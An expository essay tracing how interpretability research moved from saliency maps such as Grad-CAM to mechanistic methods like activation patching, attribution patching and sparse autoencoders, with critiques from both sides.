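Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a trained network by finding out what its parts compute and how they work together. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, coined the term to distinguish this work from the usual methods of the time, which included saliency maps.

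*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) traces the two approaches to different questions. Researchers developed Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and similar methods to find out why a network had made a particular decision, while those in mechanistic interpretability ask how a network solves a whole class of problems. The review links this newer question to models such as Inception and the language model GPT-3, which were better at applying what they had learned to new cases. Its 29 authors include Bau and Casper, who have both written about the weaknesses of saliency maps.

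The review describes some image classifiers that recognised a fish partly by the fingers of the person holding it. A saliency map could reveal this, because the fingers and the fish are in different places. Other classifiers in the review recognised elephants by the texture of their skin more than by their shape. A map that highlights the elephant doesn't show which mattered more, because the texture and the shape are in the same place.

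The third example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Researchers found that it used a Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves. The correct answer always depends on both of the numbers being added, so a saliency map that highlighted both would be right but would not show how the model adds them.

To find such mechanisms, researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Single neurons are the obvious parts, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers have used sparse autoencoders instead. These additional networks learn to represent a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. Some of these features correspond to recognisable concepts.

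The goals of AI safety research also favour this approach. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor AI systems for internal signs of dangerous behaviour, change specific mechanisms and predict what a system will do in untested situations. A heatmap helps little with any of these because it explains only one output for one input.

Casper made a related criticism in 2023, alongside his measurements on planted triggers. He argued that an attribution method shows only which features of a given input influenced the model, so it reveals little about how the model treats inputs very different from those already examined. He also suspected that users could learn as much by looking at how the model handled test examples, and he knew of no paper that had compared the two.

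Alqaraawi and colleagues had nearly done so in 2020, because their comparison group studied the same examples without maps. The maps helped slightly. Casper's other point is harder to answer with this kind of experiment, because the new photographs were similar to the examples.

Casper named the word highlighting by Ziegler and colleagues as one case in which attribution had taught people something new about a model. He thought an automated version might be useful in future.

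### Attribution inside the network

Researchers who moved to mechanistic interpretability kept much of the mathematics behind saliency maps. They often use it to measure how much one component inside the network influences another, instead of how much a pixel influences a class score.

Activation patching, a common experiment, resembles an occlusion map inside the network. The researcher replaces the activation of one component, rather than covering part of the image, and observes the output. Suppose a language model completes "the capital of France is" with "Paris". The researcher runs the model again on the same words, but gives one component the activation it had for "the capital of Italy is". If the answer changes to "Rome", that component carries information about the country. The experiment cannot identify components that carry information common to both prompts, such as the fact that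 the answer is a city.

Patching every component separately requires a run of the network for each one, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all the effects at once. Let $a$ be a component's activation for the first prompt, $a'$ its activation for the second, and $S$ the output under study, for instance the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". The first-order estimate is

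$$S(a') - S(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}.$$

One forward pass for each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the derivatives for all components. For a model with 10,000 components, this replaces about 10,000 runs with three passes. If $a'$ is zero, the formula becomes gradient times input with the sign reversed, applied to an internal activation instead of a pixel.

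Attribution patching has the same weakness as the gradient methods for images. Suppose the earlier function now takes an activation as its input, so that $S(a) = 1 - \mathrm{relu}(1 - a)$. Replacing $a = 2$ with $a' = 0$ lowers the output by 1, but the derivative at 2 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no change. Integrated Gradients avoids this error, and Sharkey and colleagues list it among the faster alternatives that work well in practice.

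This kind of error is easier to detect inside a network than in a disputed heatmap, because a researcher can use the gradient to find a few promising components and then patch them exactly. This check still misses any component whose effect the gradient wrongly estimates as zero.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how a large language model produced its answers. These graphs connect features inside the model, so a reader can follow the influences from the prompt to the answer. A saliency map relates the input to the output without showing the steps between them.

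The idea behind the randomisation tests also carried over to other methods. Sharkey and colleagues cite the 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues as a reason to treat every proposed explanation of a component as a hypothesis. A common way to explain a component is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for a pattern. But researchers have also found plausible patterns for arbitrarily chosen directions in a network's activations. These directions serve as a control, as networks with random weights do in the randomisation tests. If a method gives an equally convincing explanation for an arbitrary direction, it has not shown that the original component is special.

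### Doubts about the newer methods

Some critics think mechanistic interpretability has been as disappointing as saliency maps. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that more than a decade of such research has produced almost no practical benefit.

In March 2025, for example, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after disappointing results. Sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. In an earlier DeepMind study, researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter language model used for one task, but those components performed less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

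The commentary also gives a reason to expect such results. A modern model's weights fill terabytes, but a person can use only a short explanation. Shortening the explanation removes rare cases, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

Its account of saliency maps is less reliable. It treats them as an early form of mechanistic interpretability, whereas Sharkey and colleagues place them in a separate line of research. It also claims that saliency maps in general barely change when layers have random weights. This is partly true of guided backpropagation, the example it gives, but the plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change.

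Sharkey and colleagues accept some of the criticism of the newer methods. They write that researchers have often treated untested hypotheses as conclusions, and that current tools have not proved consistently useful in fair comparisons on realistic tasks. They also mention successes, such as a tool that helped people debug a classifier in a simplified task and edits to a language model that changed its behaviour as predicted. These results make "almost no return" too strong a description of the research, but they do not show that the tools beat simpler ones in practice.

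The two sides therefore disagree more about the research's prospects than about its record. The commentary favours representation engineering over a return to saliency maps. This method looks for patterns of activity across many neurons and uses them to monitor or change a model's behaviour, so it still involves studying the inside of the network. The commentary's author has worked on representation engineering and so is not a neutral judge of it.

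### Reasons for the change

The best-documented reason researchers moved to studying internal mechanisms is that their research questions changed. Sharkey and colleagues describe this change directly, but they wrote in retrospect and most of them work on the newer methods, so their account may make the change look more orderly than it was.

The randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* cannot have started the move to other methods. They appeared in 2018, and Sharkey and colleagues count work on feature visualisation from 2017 as early mechanistic research. Earlier critiques, such as Mahendran and Vedaldi's in 2016, could have contributed, although Sharkey and colleagues explain the move by the new research question instead. The 2018 results may have persuaded some researchers to switch later. Sharkey and colleagues cite them as evidence that some gradient-based attributions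 are independent of the model, a stronger claim than the corrected results support. But they do not reject attribution itself, since they consider it necessary for causal explanations and call for more accurate methods.

The critiques seem to have changed how researchers who develop activation maps evaluate methods. Eshghi and colleagues list the randomisation tests as one of the field's measures, alongside insertion, deletion and overlap with marked objects. The tests may also have contributed to Grad-CAM's popularity, since Grad-CAM passed them and guided backpropagation did not, but Grad-CAM has other advantages that would explain its popularity equally well.

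One of these advantages is speed. Eshghi and colleagues point out that gradient-based activation maps usually need only one forward and one backward pass, and the computation required by slower methods limits their use in pathology. Another advantage is that Grad-CAM maps are less noisy than plain gradient maps. Nguyen and colleagues gave noise as their reason for leaving the plain gradient out of their user study. Noise may explain why people prefer Grad-CAM to the plain gradient, but not why others stopped trying to identify which pixels matter to a prediction.

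The spread of transformers is a plausible reason for the decline of the DeconvNet and guided backpropagation. Both methods are defined by what they do at a ReLU, and many transformers use a smoother activation function instead. In such a network, Captum's version of either method returns the plain gradient. This does not prove that anyone stopped using them for that reason.

Research on the other maps continued after transformers arrived. The plain gradient needs only a differentiable network, and developers have adapted class activation maps to image patches. Developers now have to choose between following the attention weights, passing relevance backwards through the layers, and combining the two. Captum has also added attribution tools for language models, including a gradient-based one, so some programmers still want to know which parts of an input mattered.
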